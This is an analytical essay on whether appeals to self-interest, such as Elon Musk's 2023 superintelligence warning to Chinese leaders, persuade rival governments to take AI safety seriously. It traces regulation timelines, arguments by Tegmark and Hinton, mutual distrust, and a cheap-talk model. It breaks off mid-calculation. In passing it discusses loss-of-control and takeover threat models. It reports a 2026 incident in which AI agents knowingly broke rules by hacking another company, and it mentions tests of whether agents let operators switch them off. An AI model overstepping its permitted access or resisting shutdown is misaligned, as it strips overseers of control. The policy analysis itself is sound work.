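# Whether appeals to self-interest persuade rival governments to take AI safety seriously

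## What a self-interest appeal is and how to tell whether it worked

Governments that worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to worry about what other countries build as well as what their own companies do. The United States and China lead the field and distrust each other, so anyone who wants both to be careful needs an argument that a suspicious government has reason to accept. One candidate is an appeal to self-interest, the argument that uncontrolled AI endangers the listener's own power, security or survival, whatever it may do to everyone else. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, says he made this argument to Chinese leaders in 2023 and that it worked.

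Musk was in China from 30 May to 1 June of that year. On 12 July, in a live audio conversation on Twitter with two members of the US Congress, he said he had warned senior leaders there that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all important fields, could take power from the Chinese Communist Party. The warning "resonated", according to Butts in *Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'*. NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China* quotes Musk's explanation, "No government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence," and his inference that the Chinese were therefore "taking action on the regulatory front". The next day the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published rules for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request.

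### Three questions to ask of the story

An appeal can be credited with a change of policy only if the message reached people who could act on it, the government's conduct changed afterwards, and that change would not have happened anyway. All three conditions must be true for Musk's story to hold.

Musk certainly had access to senior Chinese officials. MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk's quiet, untweeted China trip* reconstructs the visit from Chinese government readouts and sightings on social media. He landed in Beijing on the afternoon of 30 May and met the foreign minister, Qin Gang, the same day. On 31 May he met the ministers for commerce and technology and, according to Reuters, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, the sixth-ranking official in the Party. It is harder to establish what he told them. According to the foreign ministry's press release, Musk opposed decoupling American and Chinese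 supply chains. Neither side announced the meeting with Ding.

Musk is the only source for the warning itself, though he has described it several times. Days after the trip he spoke of "very productive discussions", according to Reuters' *Elon Musk says China will initiate AI regulations* (2023). In September he told US senators in a closed meeting that he had raised superintelligence with senior Chinese officials, according to a person in the room cited in Edgerton's *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (2023). In November he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI safety had been "the main discussion" he had with China's leadership, and IoT World Today's *Elon Musk Calls AI Force for Good at AI Safety Summit* quotes him as adding that "they took it seriously". His account became somewhat stronger over time, and his repeating it does not corroborate it. The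 closest thing to Chinese confirmation is a second-hand report in Tangermann's *Elon Musk Warns Chinese Leaders That AI Could Take Over the Country* that a foreign ministry spokesperson more or less confirmed China's interest in international cooperation on AI rules. This does not confirm that any official was worried about superintelligence.

Musk also had business interests in China. Tesla's Shanghai factory made over half of the cars that the company sold worldwide in the year before the visit, as MIT Technology Review notes, and he conceded "some vested interests in China" in the July conversation, according to The Washington Times (2023). The ties have lasted. AsiaOne's *Musk praises Xi as great leader in interview with Chinese state television* (2026) dates that interview to 23 September 2026. An investor in this position has a reason to portray his hosts as sensible, and they have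 a reason to be polite about his concerns, so "resonated" may describe only their politeness. His interests arguably make it more believable that he raised the subject at all, since a man who needs Beijing's goodwill gains little by telling the Party that it might fall. It seems likely that he said something of the kind, but how his listeners took it is much less certain.

Conduct did change afterwards, since China had binding rules on generative AI by the middle of July. The problem is the last question, because the Cyberspace Administration of China had adopted those rules before Musk arrived. It released its draft on 11 April, seven weeks before he landed, according to the date on the translation by Stanford's DigiChina project, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The public had until 10 May to comment, according to Inside Privacy's *China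 Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI* (2023). The agency then adopted the measures at an internal meeting on 23 May, a week before the visit, according to the head of the final text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023).

Musk's warning could still in principle have influenced the measures. Six other government bodies had to consent to them, the order gives no date for their consent, and the heads of the agencies signed only on 10 July, so the warning could have reached one of those bodies before then. But the revisions to the April draft count against his story. The lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), judged the final version more tolerant than the draft and noted that it exempts research and development on systems not offered to the public in mainland China. One would expect a superintelligence to appear first in a laboratory's unreleased system, so officials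 alarmed by Musk's warning would hardly have exempted that work.

Musk's first account fits the timeline better than his later ones. The Korea Times' *Musk says China detailed plans to regulate AI* (2023) reports that in June he said he had learned of China's plans to regulate AI from Chinese officials.

By coincidence, Xi Jinping, China's president and the head of the Party, chaired a meeting of the Party's National Security Commission on the day Musk arrived. The official English report from China's State Council lists the need to "maintain political security" and to improve "security governance of network data and artificial intelligence" among the tasks set there. Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) describes this as a warning about AI from the top of the Party. Xinhua's Chinese report, *习近平主持召开二十届中央国家安全委员会第一次会议强调*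 (2023), puts the meeting in the afternoon of 30 May, when Musk was just arriving, which was too late for his visit to have shaped the agenda. Associated Press adds that China had spoken of the need to regulate AI as early as 2018.

So the claim that the warning led to the regulation fails on the last question. But the episode isn't evidence that such appeals fail, because the warning may have had effects that don't show up in a regulation, such as giving an official already uneasy about AI a better argument to use on colleagues. The question "would it have changed anyway?" also doesn't always have a yes-or-no answer. An appeal can partly succeed by getting a government that was bound to act eventually to act earlier or more strictly. Dates are the easiest thing to check, but the content of the measure is also useful. If the appeal concerned one danger and the new rule deals with another,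 the appeal probably did not produce the rule.

### What the appeal is and what it is easily confused with

A self-interest appeal is an argument that some measure serves the listener's power, security or prosperity, with no payment or threat attached. If it works, it does so by changing what the listener believes. Musk's warning qualifies because he described a danger he would not bring about and offered nothing in return for heeding it.

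A moral appeal asks the listener to act for the sake of others, or of everyone. On the very day that Musk landed in Beijing, hundreds of scientists and executives put out a statement through the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". A government could agree with every word and still prefer that other countries bear the cost. (It could also notice that its own people are among those who would go extinct, so in practice the same sentence can carry both kinds of appeal.)

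An inducement is a reward or threat that changes the consequences of an action for the listener without changing the listener's view of AI. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. If Washington had offered to ease those limits in return for Chinese safety rules, Beijing could have accepted without being persuaded that AI was dangerous. Inducements are sometimes hard to distinguish from appeals to self-interest. Musk offered no deal, but he came as the owner of a factory that Shanghai values for its jobs and taxes, and his hosts were almost certainly aware of that.

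Governments also learn about AI risks from people in their own countries. On 31 May, while Musk was meeting ministers, Tsinghua University in Beijing held a seminar on the security challenges of generative AI. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *The 66th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2023) lists speakers from the technology companies Baidu and iFLYTEK, and participants from institutions that included two military universities. If people like these persuaded Chinese officials, the resulting policy might look exactly like one produced by a successful foreign appeal. Judging whether an appeal worked therefore depends mostly on working out what would have happened without it, and the fact that a government acted after a warning is only weak evidence that the warning persuaded it.

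### Whose interest

An appeal to a state's self-interest can address several different interests. A ruler wants to stay in office, a ruling party wants to stay in power under this leader or the next, and the people want to be safe and prosperous, whoever governs them. Reports of Musk's warning differ on which of these interests are threatened. Edgerton, covering the July conversation for Bloomberg, describes superintelligence trying to take over the leaders' country, while Chowdhury, in *Elon Musk says he told China's leaders that if a 'digital superintelligence'*, describes it usurping the Party as well. The difference matters little for a system that nobody controls, because ruler, party and country would all lose.

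A country's ruler, ruling party and public have different interests in AI that does what its owners want. Mike Gallagher, a Republican who then chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, replied to Musk in the July conversation that Xi would use AI to cement "totalitarian control". If he was right, reliable AI surveillance would strengthen the Party against its critics, and ordinary Chinese people would lose what privacy they have left. If the same system also watched Party officials, it would strengthen Xi against his own colleagues. A measure that makes AI more obedient might therefore please the ruler most and do nothing for the country.

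China's government is fairly open about its priorities. *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025), a white paper on national security from China's State Council Information Office, lists in its contents a heading on keeping political security in first place. In Chinese official usage, political security means, above all, the Party's hold on power, which political scientists call regime security. Musk therefore appealed to the interest that Beijing ranks highest. But a party worried about its hold on power can respond by censoring chatbots more tightly, which protects it from its citizens but not from a superintelligence.

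### Which danger, and how seriously

Musk was warning about loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction in ways that its developers or a government cannot reverse. Misuse is people deliberately using AI to cause harm, such as by launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. A government can counter misuse by deciding who gets access to a system and punishing those who abuse it. Those steps do little against loss of control, since the system may cause harm even when the engineers running it are entirely loyal. An official who agrees that "AI is dangerous" may mean either risk, or something else, such as leaked data or unwelcome political speech.

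The ambiguity is worse in Chinese, where the word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" (freedom from accidents) and "security" (protection from enemies). The Commission's communiqué of 30 May uses it for political security and, a few words later, for the governance of data and AI. The official translators chose "security" both times. They could also have written "AI safety governance", which would have sounded like a reply to Musk, but the communiqué does not mention superintelligence or loss of control. Associated Press found language closer to Musk's concern in the Beijing Youth Daily, an official newspaper, which wrote of ensuring the "safety, reliability and ability to control AI". That phrase could as easily describe a chatbot that follows censorship rules.

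Even where the danger is clear, "taking AI safety seriously" can mean anything from a paragraph in a speech to giving up a weapon, so it helps to separate four levels.

1. Statements. A leader or an official document acknowledges the danger. Xi did so in April 2025 at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, shows him mentioning AI risks and calling for new laws and risk monitoring, in a speech that also stressed the importance of Chinese superiority in AI.
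2. Institutions. The government gives people a budget and a standing duty to deal with the danger, for instance by testing AI systems or watching for accidents. The Commission took a step of this general kind on 30 May 2023 when it approved guidelines for a national-security early-warning system, although the title of the guidelines does not single out AI.
3. Binding domestic rules. Companies must comply or face penalties. Guarini Global's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* calls the July 2023 measures China's first binding regulation on generative AI.
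4. Reciprocal restraint. Two or more governments each give up or delay an AI capability that they could otherwise pursue, on the understanding that the others do the same.

Restraint, the last item on this list, is much riskier than the others because a government that holds back loses something if its rival cheats. A government can issue statements, found institutes and regulate its own companies while racing ahead as fast as it likes, and good domestic rules may even help it race by making its products more trustworthy.

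Musk and Gallagher disagree in large part because they had different levels of success in mind, so both could be right. Musk pointed to domestic regulation and inferred that Beijing would join an international framework. Gallagher was prepared to suppose that Chinese leaders had taken the warning to heart, but still doubted that it would slow their AI efforts, NBC San Diego reports. When Musk called in September 2026 for American and Chinese AI laboratories to cooperate, experts thought a sweeping deal between the two governments unlikely (Ruberry, 2026, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*). An appeal that leads to a speech or a regulation has achieved something, but that is little evidence of whether the same argument could persuade a government to hold back a capability that its rival might build.

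## The view that every government has reason to fear losing control

Musk's reasoning could be right even if his visit changed nothing. If a superintelligence would unseat any government whose companies built one, then every government has a reason to be careful, whether or not a foreign businessman has pointed it out. Several prominent people in AI safety hold a general version of this view. It is the most hopeful account of how rivals might come to cooperate on AI, since it does not depend on their trusting each other or sharing any values. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

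1. An AI that nobody can control would harm the country that built it as well as that country's rivals.
2. Rulers want to keep their power.
3. Therefore a ruler who understands the danger will want measures against it, whatever else that ruler believes in.

### Who makes the argument

The boldest version comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He often speaks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. "The U.S. doesn't need to convince China to not build AGI," he says in CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), because the Chinese government wants to stay in control and would have that incentive "even if the U.S. didn't exist". (He also cites Musk's visit as evidence, which the dates do not bear out.)

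Tegmark gave a fuller version in late April 2026, on a Capitol Hill panel convened by Senator Bernie Sanders. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he expects American and Chinese national security officials to realise that whoever reaches superintelligence first will be the first to lose control of it. The American government "doesn't want to be overthrown, and I suspect the Chinese one doesn't either", he said. Out of self-interest, each government would therefore stop its own companies from building superintelligence, and would then want everyone else stopped too. On this account, a treaty would come after each side had decided that it did not want the technology.

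Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, starts from the same premises but asks less of governments. "We're all in the same boat with respect to the existential threat," he said in an early version of this argument, reported by MIT Sloan. In Shanghai in July 2025, he told a reporter that "people cooperate when interests are aligned" and that any country that found a good way to stop AI taking over would gladly share it, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. He favours giving AI something like "maternal instincts", so that it cares about people even when it is cleverer than they are, an approach he described that December in an interview with GZERO Media (2025).

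Hinton and Tegmark disagree about whether anyone can stop the technology. Hinton told his MIT audience that competition between companies and between countries made its development inevitable. Tegmark told Sanders's panel that this belief was the biggest risk. So Tegmark hopes for restraint, while Hinton hopes that governments will share safety research while they keep building. Hinton's plan only works if a country can share its safety methods without losing its lead. He is fairly cautious about this himself. The Shanghai government's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025) quotes him as saying that the techniques for making AI benevolent "may be moderately independent" of those for making it smarter. If the techniques are largely the same, a government that shared them would help its rival catch up.

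The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has collected statements about AI by Chinese leaders and scientists. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), first issued in April, describes these statements as "demonstrating their desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". In an October update, MIRI added a July 2026 speech by Xi and removed an Economist article that had interpreted Xi as sympathetic to AI "doomers".

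MIRI's reading is plausible, but the memo doesn't explain why Chinese leaders say these things. A government would make such statements if it feared for its own power, but also if it wanted more influence over global rules or hoped a richer competitor would slow down. The memo also lists scientists alongside the president and the premier, although a scientist's alarm is much weaker evidence of what a government wants. The memo is better evidence that China will talk about AI safety than that self-interest is the reason.

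### Where the premises could fail

The claim that an uncontrolled AI harms its builder is strongest for a superintelligence that takes over the world. It would make no difference to Beijing whether such a system had come from Hangzhou or San Francisco. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, go further and argue that no state has an interest in a rival losing control of one.

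Smaller accidents give rival governments a less obvious reason to fear losing control. As one example of AI knowingly breaking its rules, Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another American company. A Chinese official could reasonably have seen that as America's problem, or even as a welcome setback for a leading competitor. Governments will presumably meet small accidents before large ones, so they may conclude from the early evidence that loss of control only happens to others.

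A ruler may also doubt that the AI will escape control. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to human existence or that it is no threat. Any government can therefore find respectable experts who say that engineers will keep AI under control. If they do, whoever builds the AI keeps its benefits. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series, that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage".

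Few dispute that rulers want to keep power, but they can lose it to foreign rivals or domestic opponents as well as to AI. Rendall and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and quote a warning that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. A ruler who already expects a coup or a lost war has even less reason to be cautious.

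The premise also fits China better than the United States. American presidents leave office on a fixed date even when everything goes well, and most of them worry more about the next election than about the overthrow of the republic. Tegmark's claim that the American government doesn't want to be overthrown is right about the constitutional system, but the people running it may care more about what AI does for growth before the next election.

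Much of the argument depends on the word "understands". Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, reports that Chinese companies are working on recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI, but believe a runaway version is still a long way off, partly because they have less computing power than their American competitors. He writes that Chinese policymakers seem to agree, although he sees limited signs that Beijing is starting to take large-scale dangers more seriously. In Washington, President Trump dismissed warnings of an AI threat as a "sick conspiracy" in September 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

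Supporters of this view reply that hardly anyone has tried making this case to governments. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who sat on Sanders's panel, blamed inaction mainly on a lack of awareness and will. He did not believe that Washington had ever plainly told Beijing that AI could kill everyone and that the two of them had to stop it. That is a fair point, but it risks making the theory impossible to refute, because supporters could treat any government that acts as having understood the danger and any that doesn't as not having understood it yet. Testing the theory would require evidence of what leaders believe that doesn't come from their AI policy.

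At least two claims by people who hold this view can be checked against events. In 2024 Tegmark predicted that the United States and China would step in to ensure safety standards, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024). In November 2026 a Shanghai news site published a translated interview with Hinton under the headline that China understands AI far more deeply than the American government does (观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026)). If that is true and understanding leads to action, China should be ahead of the United States in work on loss of control, not only in regulating chatbots.

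Even a ruler who fully understood the danger might keep building AI. CBS News reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz said in September 2026, "If there are gonna be killer robots, I'd rather they be American killer robots." The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states will race despite the risk of extinction, because everyone shares that risk while only the winner gets supremacy. The South China Morning Post's *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* describes the Chinese Communist Party as so averse to powers beyond its control that its censors routinely ban supernatural stories from film and television, yet concludes that Beijing must compete anyway because others are in the race.

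This is why Tegmark may concede more than he intends when he says "even if the U.S. didn't exist". Without the United States, China could hold back and lose nothing, but in the actual world holding back protects China only from a Chinese superintelligence, not an American one. Tegmark can answer that if superintelligence cannot be controlled, there is nothing to gain by building it, and a second project only adds another chance of disaster. That answer works if disaster is close to certain, but it is weaker at the odds usually attributed to Hinton, which The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) gives as a 10 to 20 percent chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years. (Krueger says that Hinton's own figure is nearer 50 percent before he adjusts for what other experts think.) A cautious ruler would find a 10 percent risk intolerable, but a ruler who expected to be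 conquered otherwise might accept it.

Tegmark's favourite precedent is the Cold War. He told the panel that Reagan and Gorbachev had no deep trust in each other, but each side knew that a nuclear attack would be suicide and knew that the other side knew it. His case is stronger than the precedent in one respect, since an uncontrolled AI would harm its builder even if no enemy retaliated. But the fear of suicide kept the two sides only from firing their missiles, not from building tens of thousands of warheads. The precedent therefore suggests that leaders will hold back if they see building a superintelligence as similar to launching a missile, but will go ahead if they see it as similar to owning one.

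### Choosing which fear to appeal to

Someone who accepts the argument still has to decide what to say and to whom. The danger is loss of control, but the listener may care more about something else, and a persuader could start from at least four interests.

| Appeal to | Listener it suits | Measure it supports | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime security | Party leaders and security services in a one-party state | State supervision of leading laboratories; tests of whether AI systems accept being shut down | Tighter censorship and no work on loss of control |
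| National survival | Heads of government and defence officials | Reciprocal restraint on superintelligence | A crash programme to build it first |
| Protection from terrorists and criminals armed with AI | Police, cyber-defence and public health officials | Limits on access to dangerous capabilities; warnings between governments | Good locks against outsiders and no check on the AI itself |
| Economic and social stability | Economic planners, finance ministries and legislators | Rules on how companies may deploy AI | Faster adoption for the sake of growth |

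A persuader appealing to regime security might say that the Party has never let a company or a general build up power it could not check, and should not let a laboratory do so either. But the Party is already acting on the AI threats it sees. Chan lists what currently worries Chinese policymakers most, including deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that say the "wrong" things about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and AI that might set off a mass movement strong enough to topple the Party. Companies must already register most new public models with the government and put them through a series of tests. An official who is told that AI threatens the Party can therefore sincerely reply that the work is under way. A persuader who wants more has to ask for tests that a perfectly censored system might fail, such as whether an AI agent lets its operators switch it off.

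Tegmark has used the appeal to national survival on Americans. When a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called it a suicide race. His essay *The Hopium Wars*, from the same year, argues that trying to beat China to AGI is against American national security interests, whatever one's ethics. No other appeal leads so directly to restraint, but it is also the easiest to turn into an argument for building superintelligence. Convincing a defence official that superintelligence could destroy the country means convincing him that it would be enormously powerful, and he may then want it. Aschenbrenner also says that survival is at stake, but concludes that the free world must stay ahead of the authoritarian powers.

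The argument that AI safety protects against terrorists and criminals works on people who think superintelligence is science fiction. Chan points out that Chinese models are now nearly as powerful as the best American ones, so terrorists could probably use either to launch cyberattacks or design biological weapons. He says cybersecurity is one of two large-scale AI risks that have received special attention in China. Beijing had a new reason for concern in September 2026, when CBS News reports that American researchers used AI to find a flaw in WeChat, which more than 800 million people in China use.

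However, measures against misuse do little about loss of control, and the appeal may sound self-serving when Americans make it. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that China is trying to spread its cheaper open-source models around the world, while most leading American models are closed. A proposal to keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them would therefore restrict Chinese exports more than American ones.

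Economic and social stability is the least dramatic of the four and probably the easiest to turn into law. Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, told Sanders's panel that ten Chinese ministries had recently issued rules on humanlike AI services, partly to keep chatbots from forming very close relationships with children. But officials responsible for stability are usually also responsible for growth. When Hinton and other experts met Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, in July 2025, Chen told them that AI was a strategic priority for the city's development, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). In Washington, the same concern can become an argument against rules. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that rushing regulations into law would mean losing the race to China, which he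 called "a threat to every single American".

A persuader could start with the risks that governments fear more readily, then raise loss of control. The Korea Times describes the talks between Washington and Beijing as focused on financial stability and misuse, and suggests that the agenda could expand to loss of control. Whether that works probably depends on which measures come first. An incident channel, by which one government warns another of a dangerous AI event, would be as useful for a runaway system as for a criminal attack. Rules about who may download a model would not help in the same way with a runaway system, and a government that had adopted them might feel it had already done its part.

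### Whether such appeals help dictators

Another objection is moral: telling the Chinese Communist Party that AI threatens its rule amounts to advising an authoritarian government on how to stay in power. This implies that the Party's hold on power is worth protecting, and the measures it takes in response may protect it from Chinese citizens as well as from AI. A commenter on the Sanders transcript complained that the panel had ignored the risk of political elites using AI "to create a permanent authoritarian overclass". Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and Rendall and colleagues, who reject his case for racing, call this fear reasonable.

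An uncontrolled superintelligence would harm the Party's subjects along with their rulers rather than free them, so preventing one benefits the subjects even if it also benefits their government. Warning the Party about this risk does not by itself give it any new means of repression. Rendall and colleagues add that a race to keep superintelligence away from dictators might not prevent dictatorship, since an American monopoly on it could empower dictators in the United States.

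The strength of this reply depends on what the persuader asks for. The objection has little force against Tegmark's version, because a government that gives up superintelligence also gives up the most powerful tool of control it could ever have had. It has more force against Hinton's, because although he wants AI that cares about people in general, a method for giving AI dependable goals might also help a government make AI care about the Party. The objection is strongest where the persuader asks only that AI be kept obedient to the state, because that could strengthen the Party even if the danger of losing control turned out to be imaginary. A persuader troubled by this can appeal to national survival instead, and ask for the same restraint without treating the Party's rule as something to protect.

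## The view that a rival's appeal is heard as a trap

Appealing to the right fear helps only if the listener believes the speaker, and a government has reason to doubt a rival. If China slows its AI work, American companies gain ground, and vice versa. Each government therefore has a motive to tell the other that AI is dangerous whether or not it is. Sceptics about self-interest appeals think this motive matters more than the quality of the argument, because any argument for slowing down sounds like a trick when it comes from the country that would benefit.

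A sceptic can accept that AI is dangerous and that the Party fears for its power. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, grants in the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) that the Party "wouldn't take kindly to an uncontrollable AI undermining its rule". But he thinks it "a huge leap" to infer that Beijing would want to negotiate about that risk, particularly while it believes it is behind in AI. A government could accept everything Tegmark says about superintelligence, work on its own safeguards in private, and still treat foreign proposals as attempts to hold it back.

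### Why Beijing distrusts American warnings

The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, as saying that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". The quotation appears in the article's account of the two governments' first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, where the Chinese side soon turned the conversation to American export controls.

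Sullivan gave a second explanation in the same interview. He said the Chinese were "not as AGI-pilled" as the Americans, meaning less convinced that AGI would transform everything, and so found talk of losing control "a bit abstract". Officials who find a danger abstract might respond to a better explanation of it, but the same explanation may only make officials who suspect a trap more suspicious. According to the Los Angeles Times, Sullivan also thought that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, sincerely believed that AI called for some cooperation, though with much less urgency than the Americans felt, and that their urgency has since grown. He therefore doesn't think suspicion rules out agreement.

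The suspicion is older than AI, according to *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an article by Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council. He writes that leading strategists in China's military describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He expects Beijing to treat any agreement that limits its AI as a form of arms control. He also points out that Chinese leaders have never been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which gave American and Russian negotiators a visceral fear of catastrophe.

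McGuire reports the strategists' views second-hand, and evidence of Chinese bad faith would help his case for tighter export controls. But the reading of history that he attributes to them has scholarly support. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that American negotiators sought to limit Soviet advantages in numbers while leaving their own strengths in high technology unconstrained. A Chinese official who knew that history would wonder which American strength a US proposal on AI would leave untouched.

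In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone would argue the opposite, yet Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk* reports that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. The article attributes the delay to Chinese scepticism about American proposals for reducing risk, but it also mentions that Russia had opposed similar language and that signing would set Beijing apart from Moscow. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of distrust than it first appears.

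American chip policy gives Beijing a more recent reason for suspicion, and Sullivan ran much of that policy himself. Under what became known as the Sullivan doctrine, the United States tried to stay several generations ahead of China in semiconductors and AI, according to The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026). The same administration thus told Beijing that China must not have the best chips and that both countries ought to worry about where AI was heading. Acting on either message would slow Chinese AI, so the simplest explanation for both is a wish to keep China behind. Chinese officials could believe this even if every American in the talks was sincere.

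*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a forum post written from China in April 2023 under a pseudonym, imagines how an American warning about AI would reach China's leaders. A scientist would have to tell a friend on the Politburo that a few "fringe scientists" in America wanted a treaty to limit AI "right as they are doing their hardest to cripple our own AI development", and that he believed they meant well. The post is one person's opinion and gives no sources. Still, it describes a risk that is easy to miss from abroad. Chinese scientists who repeat an American warning could look foolish or disloyal, so even those who agree with it may keep quiet.

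Chinese experts also can't always check what Americans tell them. In the spring of 2026, Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed both governments. Semafor, citing The New York Times, notes that Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to it. The company had good reason to keep such a tool from a rival state, but the refusal left Chinese researchers judging the danger largely from what Americans chose to publish.

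### Why Washington distrusts Chinese proposals

American officials reason similarly about China. The Los Angeles Times reports that President Trump, attacking critics of AI and data centres in September 2026, wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China" and accused China of stirring up American opposition to data centres. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he would be wary of an AI channel with Beijing because it would probably involve intellectual property theft.

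Past negotiations add to this suspicion. In May the Los Angeles Times described a familiar pattern in which Beijing says it is behind, wins easier terms as a result, and leaves Washington regretting the deal. Its examples were China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the talks on cybersecurity under President Obama. Even China's professed lack of interest in AGI worries some Americans. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the newspaper that people in American AI circles find this so hard to believe that they wonder whether it is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". Beijing could say very little to reassure someone who suspects deception both when China warns about AGI and when it seems indifferent to it.

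Some of the American caution has a technical basis. Sharing safety research, as Hinton proposes, could help a rival catch up, and RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives examples of how. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training a system to give answers that people rate highly, can teach a model to respect freedom and equality or to follow Party ideology. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also help train it to carry them out. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases led to more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips. An American who accepts this has a reason to refuse safety cooperation even with Chinese partners he trusts.

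Some American arguments for talking to Beijing would make Chinese officials who read them more suspicious. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials defend safety talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible argument to make to a doubtful Congress, but it's also exactly the purpose a Chinese security official would fear the talks had.

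Politicians and companies in Washington also have domestic reasons to talk about China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that they cite the race with China to oppose safety rules at home. He quotes OpenAI's warning to the American government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Some of them may believe what they say, and the race is real enough. But if the rival's ambition is the standard argument against regulation, a Chinese proposal for mutual restraint threatens that argument as well as America's technological lead. Abiri teaches law at Peking University, and a hostile reader in Washington might dismiss his work for that reason.

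### What a warning is worth when it costs nothing

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for a message that someone can send without giving anything up or committing to anything. Crawford and Sobel gave the standard analysis in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). They model a sender who knows something the listener doesn't, and a listener whose action then affects them both. They find that a sender whose interests differ from the listener's can still convey some information, but only in rough categories, and that the listener can generally learn more when their interests are closer.

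An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the danger of AI is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the sender knows it. The listener wants its level of caution to equal the danger. The sender wants the listener's caution to be 0.1 higher than that, because the sender gains when the listener slows down. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the listener's caution and the level that side wants. If the listener took every report literally, the sender would overstate the danger by 0.1. The listener would expect this and subtract 0.1, the sender would exaggerate further, and the listener could no longer rely on exact reports.

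In this example, the sender can still credibly report whether the danger is below or above 0.3, but nothing more precise. A listener that hears "below" sets its caution at 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and one that hears "above" sets it at 0.65. A sender that knows the danger is exactly 0.3 would like the listener to choose 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it gains nothing by sending the wrong message. If the gap between what the two sides want shrinks from 0.1 to 0.02, the sender can credibly distinguish five levels of danger. If the gap is 0.25 or more, the listener should ignore whatever the sender says.

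The sceptics think that Washington and Beijing are in roughly that last position on superintelligence. A simpler calculation, again with illustrative numbers, shows what this means for a warning. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 0.30 chance that the danger is real. It believes that Washington would warn it with probability 0.95 if the danger were real and 0.90 if it weren't, because a slower China suits Washington either way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives Beijing's belief after the warning:

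(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 ÷ 0.915 ≈ 0.31

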